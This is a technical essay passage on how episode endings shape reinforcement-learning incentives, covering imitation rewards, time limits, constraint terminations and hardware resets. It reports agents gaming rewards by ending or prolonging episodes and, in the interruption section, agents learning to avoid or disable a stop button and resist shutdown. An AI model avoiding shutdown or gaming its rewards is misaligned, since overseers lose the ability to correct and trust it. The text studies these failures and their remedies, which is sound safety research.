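Unlike the pit task, where a designer chose the rewards, *adversarial imitation learning* uses a classifier to supply rewards to an agent that is learning to copy an expert. The classifier estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent earns more for steps with a higher D. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed that common implementations learn the reward for every ordinary step but leave the reward after the end of an episode at zero. Whether the agent gains by ending an episode early then depends on the formula that turns D into a reward.

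One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, whatever the classifier has learned. Another, log D, is always negative, so every further step reduces the agent's total reward. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign. But early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the clumsy agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode quickly instead of imitating the expert.

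Kostrikov and colleagues work through a case with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing. With the always-positive reward formula, the expert's two moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48, and the backward move earns almost nothing because the expert never makes it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total return is about 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour. The agent therefore gets a higher return by repeating part of the demonstration than by copying it exactly.

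They also tested the formula on its own. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop without falling, they replaced the classifier with one that returned D = 0.5 for everything. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because it received a constant positive reward for as long as it stayed upright. A researcher who saw that score might have credited the imitation method. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, the same formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

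Negative rewards work for tasks with a goal only if reaching the goal is the sole way to end the episode. Otherwise, an agent can avoid further penalties by ending it another way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive, negative and mixed-sign rewards in small grid worlds. Agents with positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment. Agents with negative rewards did well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In GoToDoor, where episodes can end in several ways, they had shorter episodes and a lower success rate than agents with mixed-sign rewards. Episode length alone would have been misleading here, because shorter episodes can also mean that agents are completing the task faster.

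*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests for this problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should keep going. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should end the episode at once. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes passes EarlyTerm− but fails EarlyTerm+, and one biased towards continuing does the opposite.

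Three implementations of GAIL, a well-known imitation algorithm, gave conflicting results. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third passed EarlyTerm− and failed EarlyTerm+. All three are called GAIL in the literature, so a published comparison could easily depend on which implementation the researchers used.

Rewards learned from human preferences have a related problem. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm fits a reward that explains the choices. Adding a constant to every reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the constant can't be inferred from the person's choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this constant can nevertheless determine whether ending an episode is desirable. The agent may then seek or avoid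 endings because of a value that the fitting process set arbitrarily.

### Time limits mistaken for endings

Even when the rewards are right, an algorithm can treat a time limit as a real ending. Many algorithms use each step to move their estimate of a state's value towards r + γv, where r is the reward received, γ is the discount factor and v is the estimated value of the next state. Using one estimate to improve another is called *bootstrapping*. At a termination, the target is r alone. An algorithm that mistakes truncation, where a time limit cuts the episode short, for termination uses r alone there too.

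The robot in the earlier example earns 1 per step for staying upright, and its true value is 10 at γ = 0.9. If its situation looks the same at every step and episodes last 10 steps, one update in ten comes from a timeout and leaves out future reward. The algorithm averages that update with the nine that include future reward, so the estimate settles where v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, which gives about 5.3.

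With negative rewards, the error makes the agent underestimate the penalty for waiting. Suppose the pit task has a limit of 6 steps, too few to reach the goal. Standing still until time runs out returns −6, which is better than −7 for the pit, so the robot learns to stand still. Deployed without a limit, it would keep standing still and lose a point per step indefinitely.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that if a time limit exists only to give the agent varied experience, the algorithm should still bootstrap from the estimated value of the last state when time runs out. They trained a Hopper agent this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the same correction helped most on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach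 the time limit more readily. Because the correction depends on the accuracy of the value estimate at the cut-off, Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time remains. Giving agents this information improved results on many standard control tasks, but it also led them to exploit the end of the episode. A Hopper agent with 300 steps learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining distance because the fall came too late to reduce its reward. The paper reduces this to a small problem in which a jump earns a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap with a penalty of 1 at every later step. An agent that observes the remaining time waits until the last step to jump, so it collects the reward and avoids the penalties.

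In another of their tasks, a vehicle is in a slow queue of cars, several places from its exit. Staying in the queue advances it one place with probability 0.5 per step. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so the only penalty for a collision is losing the chance of that reward. With one place to go and unlimited time, staying in the queue is certain to succeed, while repeated overtaking succeeds only 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the time. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying with 0.5. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by taking more risk as the deadline approaches, although few passengers would want it to.

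### Testing the remedies

The usual remedies change either the size of the rewards or what happens after the ending. Their effects on the pit task, without discounting and with a limit of 100 steps, are as follows:

| Version of the task | Goal | Pit | Loitering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, −1 per step | −10 | −7 | −100 | Pit |
| 2 added to every step | 30 | −3 | 100 | Loitering |
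| Pit penalty raised to 9 | −10 | −11 | −100 | Goal |
| Step reward of 0 | 10 | −5 | 0 | Goal |
| Potential-based shaping, zero at every ending | 10 | 13 | −80 | Pit |
| Pit charges 0.1 per step until the limit | −10 | −16.8 | −100 | Goal |

The simplest repair is a larger terminal penalty, but how large it must be depends on the alternatives. If a wall blocks the goal, the robot can only enter the pit or wander for 100 steps, and the penalty must exceed 98 to make wandering the better choice. A penalty large enough for every situation can make the agent too cautious. Suppose the last step to the goal carries a 10% risk of slipping into a pit. With a penalty of P, the average return from trying for the goal is −11 − P/10, so once P exceeds 890, the robot gets a higher return by wandering until time runs out.

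Agents may not reliably learn to avoid even a very large penalty. Saunders and colleagues gave some Road Runner agents a penalty for dying that exceeded the best achievable return by 15,000, but the agents still sometimes died. At random times, an agent got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly. In Pong, where agents were forbidden to enter a zone near the bottom of the screen, the researchers traced the failures to forgetting. An agent that avoids a penalty for long enough stops seeing examples of it and has to make the mistake again. The training algorithm can also limit the size of a penalty. The one they used for Space Invaders clips every reward to +1 or −1, so no single penalty can outweigh the rewards from a whole episode.

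Non-negative step rewards remove the incentive to end an episode early to avoid further penalties. If the step reward is zero, the robot still goes to the goal but has no reason to hurry unless future rewards are discounted. If it is positive, the robot has an incentive to loiter. A positive step reward meant to discourage crashing can also discourage the fallback that designers want, because a controlled stop that terminates the episode ends the rewards just as a crash does.

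*Potential-based shaping* gives an agent hints along the way while leaving the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the extras add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. If every terminal state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single moves around a loop can still earn positive extras, but no policy can raise its total by looping. The list of gaming examples includes a 1998 bicycle agent whose designers rewarded progress towards a goal without penalising movement away from it. It learned to ride in circles around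 the goal. Under a potential, riding away would have cost it what riding closer had earned.

For the same reason, shaping with zero terminal potential cannot fix the pit problem. It adds 20 to all three returns in the table, so the pit stays 3 ahead of the goal. The best policy of the original task stays best, even if that policy is to jump into a pit. If the designer forgets to set the terminal potentials to zero, the last term remains and acts as a hidden reward or penalty for particular endings. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the one that can change the best policy. A pit 22 steps from the goal would have a potential of −22, which would add a penalty of 22 and happen to solve the problem. With a different potential, the same oversight could make the pit more attractive.

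An explicit *absorbing state* lets the designer choose the reward that follows termination, which is otherwise implicitly zero. Instead of ending, the episode moves into a state that leads only to itself, and the agent keeps receiving that state's reward. If all runs continue to the same horizon, adding a constant to every reward, including those in the absorbing state, no longer changes how the runs rank. For rewards learned from preferences, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* recommends including such transitions with a reward of zero, which fixes the otherwise arbitrary constant.

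Kostrikov and colleagues go further and let the classifier learn the absorbing state's reward from the expert's data. The simulated arm then quickly learned its task from human demonstrations. But they use the same absorbing state for every ending, so a fall and a success earn the same reward afterwards, and only the steps before the ending can distinguish them. They also tried adding the absorbing state's total discounted future reward to the last step's reward, which is mathematically equivalent, but training was much less stable.

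An absorbing state with a reward of zero leaves the original pit task unchanged. If the designer penalizes the robot 0.1 for each step it lies in the pit, entering the pit lowers its return by a further 9.8 by the time limit, and the goal becomes the better choice. Any penalty above about 0.03 per step is enough here. For a real machine, the penalty should reflect the harm the machine can do or suffer while stopped.

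## Training safer behaviour by ending episodes early

The robot in the pit task ended its episodes to escape a penalty on every step. If the remaining steps would instead earn positive rewards, ending the episode takes those rewards away. A designer can therefore give an agent a reason to obey a safety constraint by ending the episode whenever the agent breaks it.

Ending episodes early discourages violations only if future reward is positive. If every step carried a penalty, the agent would learn to break the constraint to end the episode, just as the robot learned to enter the pit.

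The reward on the last step of an episode also matters, and it differs between common test environments. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on training with recovery interventions, gives the simulated runner HalfCheetah a penalty of 1 on the step that ends an episode and gives the quadruped Go1 nothing. Ant still receives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus penalties for moving, on the step where it fails. A researcher who moves a training method from one robot to another may therefore change the penalty for failing without noticing.

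### Ending at the first violation

Researchers usually model a task with safety limits as a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent receives a reward and a cost, and it must collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a budget C. A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiple during training.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the constraint with early termination. The modified task keeps a running total of the cost and continues as normal until the total exceeds C. The agent then moves to an absorbing state and receives a termination reward, rₑ.

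If rₑ is low enough, the best policy in the new task is also the best policy that satisfies the constraint in the old one. This is because a policy that stays within the budget never triggers the ending and keeps its full return, while one that exceeds the budget gets only the reward it has collected up to that point, plus rₑ. For example, if the best safe policy returns 20 and an unsafe one can collect 26 before its episode ends, any rₑ below −6 makes the safe policy better. The result covers deterministic tasks of fixed length and assumes that some policy can satisfy the constraint.

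Early termination can also speed up learning, because the agent doesn't spend time exploring forbidden states. For tasks with a finite number of states, Sun and colleagues compare the worst-case regret (the total reward lost while learning) of early termination and ordinary learning. With 100 states, 40 of them forbidden, the worst-case regret of ordinary learning is at least 100/61, or about 1.6, times as large. The comparison is biased towards early termination, because the bound for ordinary learning comes from a task whose constraint rules nothing out.

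An agent whose episodes keep ending early sees little beyond the area around its starting point. Sun and colleagues therefore add a small recurrent network to TD3, a standard learning algorithm. The network summarises the last few states, actions and rewards, and is meant to help the agent generalise to places it has not visited. At each step the agent acts, stores the result and updates its networks. If the step incurred a cost, the algorithm adds rₑ to the reward and ends the episode.

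They tested this in a maze with lava, where the agent had 32 steps to get from the centre to a target on the right-hand edge. Each step at the target earned 30 and every other step lost 0.1. An agent that had not yet found the target could avoid up to 3.2 in step penalties by entering the lava to end the episode, but an rₑ of −10 made this worse than continuing. The method succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials on the easy version and 8 out of 10 on the hard one. TD3 alone succeeded in 2 out of 10 on each, and two established methods for constrained tasks succeeded in at most 4 on the easy version and 1 on the hard one.

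Other tasks allow some violations, such as a total cost of 25 per episode from entering hazardous areas. Sun and colleagues set this budget to zero and ended the episode at the first violation. On a simulated car, this gave more reward and less cost than tracking the budget. They also note that the method fails if an agent starts inside a hazardous ring that it is allowed to cross once, because every episode ends at the ring and the agent never learns how to behave outside it.

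Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage that the agent doesn't have to learn what to do after a violation, since an ideal policy never causes one. But a gust of wind can push a real machine past a limit that its policy would otherwise have kept it within, and an agent trained this way has no experience of what to do next.

### Scaling the loss to the violation

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, proposed a graded version for legged robots. CaT stands for "Constraints as Terminations". Each violation carries a probability of termination, δ, that grows with its size:

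δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(vᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

Here vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if the robot is within it. The scale mᵢ is a moving average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for it. Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres and the robot applies 3.6. If m is 1.2 and p is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125. As the robot improves, m shrinks, so the same violation later gives a higher probability of termination.

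The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. On average, this has the same effect as ending the episode at random with probability δ, but the robot carries on from where it is. In PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, this takes a few lines of code, which multiply each reward by 1 − δ and replace the yes-or-no flag for the end of an episode with δ.

Because the robot carries on, it can learn that some responses to a violation are better than others. Suppose it earns 1 per step with γ = 0.9, so that its future is worth 10, and δ is 0.125 for every step spent beyond a limit. The return from the start of the violation is then:

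| Steps spent beyond the limit | Hard termination (δ = 1) | Graded termination (δ = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Never returns | 0 | 4.1 |

Under graded termination, the robot keeps more of its future reward the sooner it gets back within the limit. It has no such incentive to recover quickly under hard termination, because it loses all future reward as soon as it crosses the limit.

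The last row also shows a weakness, because a robot that never returns still keeps 4.1. If violating the limit earned it 3 per step instead of 1, it would keep about 12.4, more than the 10 for behaving well, and the best policy would be to violate the limit permanently. The designer can raise p to prevent this, but then a robot that recovers also earns less.

The method also needs rewards that are zero or positive, because multiplying a negative sum of future rewards by 0.875 increases it. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume such rewards and note that this loses no generality as long as rewards have a lower bound. But adding a constant to remove the negative values increases the future reward the robot loses when it violates a constraint, which makes every constraint stricter.

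Chane-Sane and colleagues used CaT (Constraints as Terminations) to train a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms. They set p, the maximum probability of termination, to 1 for knee or body collisions and hard foot impacts. For the other constraints, including torque, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot could explore before enforcement became stricter. On flat ground in simulation, CaT earned an average total reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated method, N-P3O, earned 593 and exceeded it 8% of the time. When any violation ended the episode, the robot earned 0. The researchers suggest that an untrained robot is always violating some constraint, so its reward stops before it can learn.

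The hard-termination baseline was a version of CaT modified to resemble the method of Sun and colleagues, but apparently without their recurrent network. Hard termination failed in this training set-up, but this does not show that their full method would also have failed.

The researchers then tested the trained controllers on the real robot, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. The robot got over stairs, a slope and a platform in 79% of attempts, exceeding the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It did worst at climbing stairs sideways, which it often would not do and managed in only 42.5% of attempts. When the researchers expressed the task itself as a constraint, so that failing to follow the commanded speed also reduced future reward, sideways success rose to 85% and overall success to 91%, but the robot exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. These experiments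 show that a robot can learn despite constant violations, but they are only indirect evidence about recovery because none of them pushed the robot past a limit to see how it recovered.

Others have since adopted the method. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) used it to train Bolt, a two-legged robot, in simulation before transferring the controller to the real robot. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied it to legged robots that also handle objects. The paper notes that CaT gives up the general idea of a cost budget and argues that most robot control does not need one.

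Two papers from October 2026 assess the formula's use of the maximum over constraints differently. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that only the worst violation counts. If excess torque and excess joint speed each give δ = 0.1, both together also give 0.1, so a robot that is already breaking one limit can break the other without increasing δ. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) describes the maximum as useful because several small violations can't add up to an overwhelming penalty and engineers can add constraints without retuning the rest. Both points are correct, and whether to use the maximum probably depends on whether violations become more dangerous in combination.

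### Inferring why a person stopped the agent

In the methods above, the designer writes down the constraints. A passenger who tells a driverless car to stop may not say why, and may be reacting to several things the car did over the last minute. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this situation. Each action in each state has a cost that the agent can't see, and the observer's discomfort is the running total. At every step, the observer ends the episode with probability

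ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The terms c₁ to cₕ are the costs so far, and b sets the observer's patience. With b = 5 and a cost of 1 per annoyance, the chance of termination is 0.7% per step at the start, 12% after three annoyances and 50% after five. Past annoyances continue to count, so an agent that behaves perfectly after three of them still has a 72% chance of termination within the next ten steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are zero after termination, so lengthening an episode never lowers the total reward.

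The agent can estimate the hidden costs because steps without an intervention also provide evidence. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error for a given action in a given state shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Estimation is hardest when the observer almost always or almost never intervenes, because additional cost then barely changes the probability of intervention.

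Their practical algorithm, TermPG, repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm cuts them into overlapping stretches labelled by whether they ended in termination.
2. Three neural networks learn to predict the labels by assigning a cost to each step.
3. The algorithm takes the lowest of the three estimates for each step, so that uncertainty does not scare the agent away from unfamiliar actions, and adds the running total to what the agent observes.
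4. It updates the policy, discounting future rewards by the estimated probability of surviving to collect them.

The main test was Backseat Driver, a driving game in which the agent earns rewards for overtaking on a five-lane road. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked coins, and the agent could learn this only from being stopped. TermPG scored 8.7, compared with 5.3 for a standard algorithm that ignored the cause of terminations and 5.9 for one with a fixed penalty for each termination. Without the survival-based discount, TermPG scored 6.9.

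In another version, five people watched recorded driving and ended it when they felt "continual discomfort", which gave 512 examples. A model trained on these examples then played the passenger. TermPG scored 8.3, or 11.8 with an extra penalty for estimated discomfort, while the standard algorithm scored 4.9. No person took part while the agent learned, so the result depends on how well the model imitated the five people.

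Unlike the other two approaches, this one can teach an agent to drive more carefully when the passenger is close to losing patience, because the agent observes its estimated total cost. The agent can also recover from earlier mistakes, since the model allows negative costs for behaviour that makes up for them, and the passenger in Backseat Driver forgets anything more than 30 decisions old. But the agent learns only how to avoid being stopped, because the model gives it zero reward after a stop, even though a real passenger would still be in the stationary car.

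### Agents that avoid interruption

In Backseat Driver, the agent can prolong its episodes only by driving in a way the passenger likes. A physical robot may also be able to prolong its episodes by avoiding the person with the stop button or disabling the button. *Interruption* here means a person overriding the agent, whether or not the episode ends.

The incentive to avoid being switched off is fairly general. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a result by Turner and colleagues about agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Many models represent shutdown as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, so only a very particular reward function makes shutdown the best choice. The paper adds that avoiding shutdown does not by itself lead to disempowering people, and that a further argument would be needed to connect the two.

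Learning can produce the same bias even when the designer's rewards are correct. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The average reward for a trip outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

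Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as part of its environment. During an interruption, a separate *interruption policy* chooses the agent's actions, for example making it step back from a cliff. In vehicle terminology, this policy is the fallback. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, however people interrupt it, it still learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates this as a requirement that the learned policy have the same expected value in the long run whether or not people interrupted the training.

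Whether an algorithm meets the definition depends on how it values the next state. *Q-learning* is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. It values the next state using the best action available there, even if the agent then takes a different one. *Sarsa* is *on-policy* and uses the action the agent takes next, including one that a person forces on it.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, which is worth 1.8 in total. It can also move to a place where it earns 1 per step but a person may force it into an action that earns nothing. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. Sarsa learns the lower value and stays where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns a value of 2 and moves. Sarsa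 becomes safe as well if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The guarantee requires the agent to learn the true values, so it must keep trying every action in every state. It can't do that if every interruption succeeds, so Orseau and Armstrong let it ignore some commands early on and require the share it obeys to approach 100% over time. One of their schedules obeys a share of 1 − 1/log t at step t, which reaches 95% only after about 485 million steps. Another is based on the number of visits to each state and reaches 95% after 400 visits. Few operators would accept a stop button that fails one time in twenty, so these schedules suit a simulator better than a working robot.

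*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed a different remedy, in which the interrupted agent continues in a simulation. As far as the agent can tell, it is still working and collecting reward, so the interruption causes no loss of reward for it to learn from. This works only if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real environment.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory in a small grid. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of holding the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off this route disables the interruption. The direct route returns 42 if the agent gets through, which takes 8 steps, and −100 if it is held, for an average of −29. The route via the button takes 12 steps and returns 38, so an agent that maximises reward should press the button.

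The researchers wanted the agent to leave the button alone, so their hidden safety score counts only the episodes without an interruption. On that score, the direct route gets 42 and the route that presses the button gets 38. They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. Rainbow did so only after a small code change that made it record the move that actually happened when an interruption overrode the agent's choice. Otherwise, it would have treated the chosen move as the reason the agent was stuck.

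The result does not establish whether the training methods for the robots described above are safely interruptible, because PPO and TermPG's policy updates are on-policy. Leike and colleagues note that a simple modification sometimes makes such methods safely interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether this can always be done easily.

More recent work tries to make agents neutral about how long an episode lasts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have preferences only between episodes of the same length. Their agents collected coins in gridworlds with buttons that postponed shutdown. The reward function, DReST, encourages an agent to make each possible length equally likely and to collect as many coins as it can within whichever length occurs. The trained agents came close to the best possible result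 on both measures. However, with two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent would still postpone shutdown half the time, so neutrality does not ensure that an agent accepts shutdown. Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to stop when continuing is dangerous.

Researchers have also begun to run the off-switch test on language-model agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it among several tasks from the 2017 suite. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives agents the grid's layout and rules without mentioning safety, so they must learn from experience which actions are dangerous. It also recreates the suite's safety problems in office tasks such as migrating a database or reviewing compliance.

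## What stopping costs in simulation and on hardware

When a simulated episode ends, the agent's rewards stop and the simulator resets the scene. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), for example, simulated cars receive a reward of 1 for reaching their goal and then vanish from the road, whereas a real car still needs somewhere to stand when it arrives. The paper describes what an agent should do after reaching its goal as "ill-defined".

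### The cost of a physical stop

A real machine stays where it stopped. It takes up space, it may be damaged, and someone usually has to recover it. The cost of the stop is roughly

S = cT + R

where c is the running cost per minute at rest, T is the number of minutes until the machine is out of the way, and R is the one-off cost of recovery, such as a tow or a repair. This is the S in the stopping threshold.

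Suppose the hazard ahead is the same in a simulator and on the road, and continuing has an expected cost of 5 in both. In the simulator, stopping costs 0, so the agent should stop. On the road, with c = 0.5, T = 20 and R = 0, stopping costs 10, so the agent should continue. An agent that learned in the simulator would still stop on the road, which costs 5 more on average than continuing.

Other stops would change the answer again:

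| Stop | c | T | R | S | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stop |
| In a live lane for 20 minutes | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Continue |
| In a live lane for 4 minutes | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Stop |
| On the shoulder for 20 minutes | 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| On the shoulder for an hour, then a tow | 0.05 | 60 | 8 | 11 | Continue |

For a car stopped in traffic, much of c is the risk that another vehicle hits it. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 2,000 per minute and a collision does harm of 1,000, that risk adds 0.5 to c.

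T depends mostly on other people and can vary widely. If nine stops in ten clear in 2 minutes and the tenth takes 182, the average is 20 minutes. A designer who looked only at typical stops would estimate S as 1, when its average is 10.

The simplest way to include S in training is to end the episode with a reward of −S instead of zero. The penalty has to depend on where and how the agent stops, because if every stop carries the same penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer the shoulder to the middle lane. Someone therefore has to estimate c, T and R for different places.

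### Learning with few resets

When researchers train a robot on hardware, they have to stop after almost every episode so that someone can put the robot and its objects back. Robots can also get into states they cannot leave, and then learning halts until a person intervenes.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, reduced these interruptions by training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return to the starting state. The two alternate as follows:

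1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well the agent could get back to the start after that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, Qmin, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an *early abort*.
3. Otherwise the agent carries out the action and the forward policy continues, until an abort or the end of the attempt. The reset policy then tries to return to the start.
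4. If the reset policy has failed N times in a row, the agent calls for a *hard reset* by a person.

If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, the estimate is the probability q that the agent can return. Suppose that going ahead gains V, aborting loses nothing, and getting stuck loses S, the cost of a hard reset. Going ahead is worthwhile if V is greater than (1 − q)S, so the threshold Qmin should be 1 − V/S. With V = 1, Qmin is 0.5 when S is 2 and 0.98 when S is 50. Eysenbach and colleagues set Qmin by hand, but they note that the choice of N should depend on the cost of a hard reset.

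In a small simulated grid, raising Qmin from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a harder task, a simulated arm had to push a puck to a target without knocking it out of reach. With one reset attempt allowed, the arm needed 64% fewer hard resets than if a person had restored the scene after every episode. Allowing four attempts cut hard resets to about 14% of that baseline and reduced the reward by less than a quarter. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth of the usual resets and earned a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

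Running the forward policy continuously, with no resets of any kind, failed even where no mistake could be permanent. In a task where the agent had to swing a ball into a cup, it collected the maximum reward by keeping the ball there after catching it, so it got little practice at catching. Resets give an agent varied experience as well as a way to recover from bad states.

The method cannot prevent every mistake, because the agent learns to avoid a dangerous state only after getting stuck in it or in a similar one. It can also be too cautious. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several value functions at once to measure uncertainty. In the grid, agents that aborted when any one estimate, or the average, fell below a high threshold failed to solve the task. Only agents that waited for all the estimates to fall below it explored enough to succeed. The researchers also treated all hard resets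 as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They proposed giving each type of reset its own penalty but did not test this.

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) defined a standard problem for learning with little human help and introduced a set of simulated tasks called EARL. They found that both ordinary methods and methods designed for this setting performed poorly as human interventions became rarer.

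More recent results suggest that part of the difficulty comes from where each attempt begins. Many robot controllers learn from demonstrations that all start with the arm in the same position. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work without regular episodes, found that they learned less efficiently when scene resets were rarer. But a robot can return its own arm to the standard position without help or touching the scene. Doing this between tasks raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points, or by 10 points when scene resets were eight times rarer. Some learning algorithms also need changes. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tested several modified versions of a standard algorithm, and only one learned a task on a real robot without resets.

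In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time, total joint movement and number of human interventions for every attempt by a home-built robot arm. The arm practised two tasks that undo each other, moving a cube into a tray and taking it out again. In an early ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 56% of the time the arm spent executing its policies. In two attempts at the end of the session, each lasting about 48 seconds, the arm hovered just above the cube without grasping it. Its scheduler would have kept scheduling attempts indefinitely.

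The obvious remedy is to call a person after two failures in a row. Telrandhe and Sharma compared this rule with one that called for help only when the cube was out of reach:

| | Help only when out of reach | Help also after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 30.9 minutes | 20.1 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
| Human interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
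| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The retry limit did not help, apparently because failures did not come in streaks. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 60% for all placing attempts. Most of the extra human time was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, and one such repair took 130 seconds. The limit itself added little. The difference in success rates could also be due to chance, since there were only five sessions.

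The logs also show when asking for help would have been worthwhile. A requested reset took a person 8.8 seconds, and a success took about 50 seconds of robot time. If both kinds of time count equally, a reset is worthwhile only when a fresh start raises the chance of success by at least 17 percentage points or so. When Telrandhe and Sharma applied this rule to their logs, it never called for a reset, because a fresh start never looked better than another try. The rule has not yet controlled the arm, and never asking for help would be wrong for a robot that was truly stuck.

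The 11 interventions in 51 minutes, including those to set up the cube at the start of a session, average about one every five minutes. Well-chosen tasks can reduce the need for intervention. Telrandhe and Sharma cite earlier work by Gupta and colleagues, who trained a robot hand for over 60 hours without human resets by using tasks that reset one another.

Published counts of human help are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports the share of steps during which a person controls the robot, so putting objects back between episodes would not affect the figure. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator performs the whole task during the first three to five episodes, and again after five failures in a row. To estimate S, an engineer would need the minutes of human work per hour of robot time,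 including time the robot spends waiting for someone.

### An audit of driving rewards

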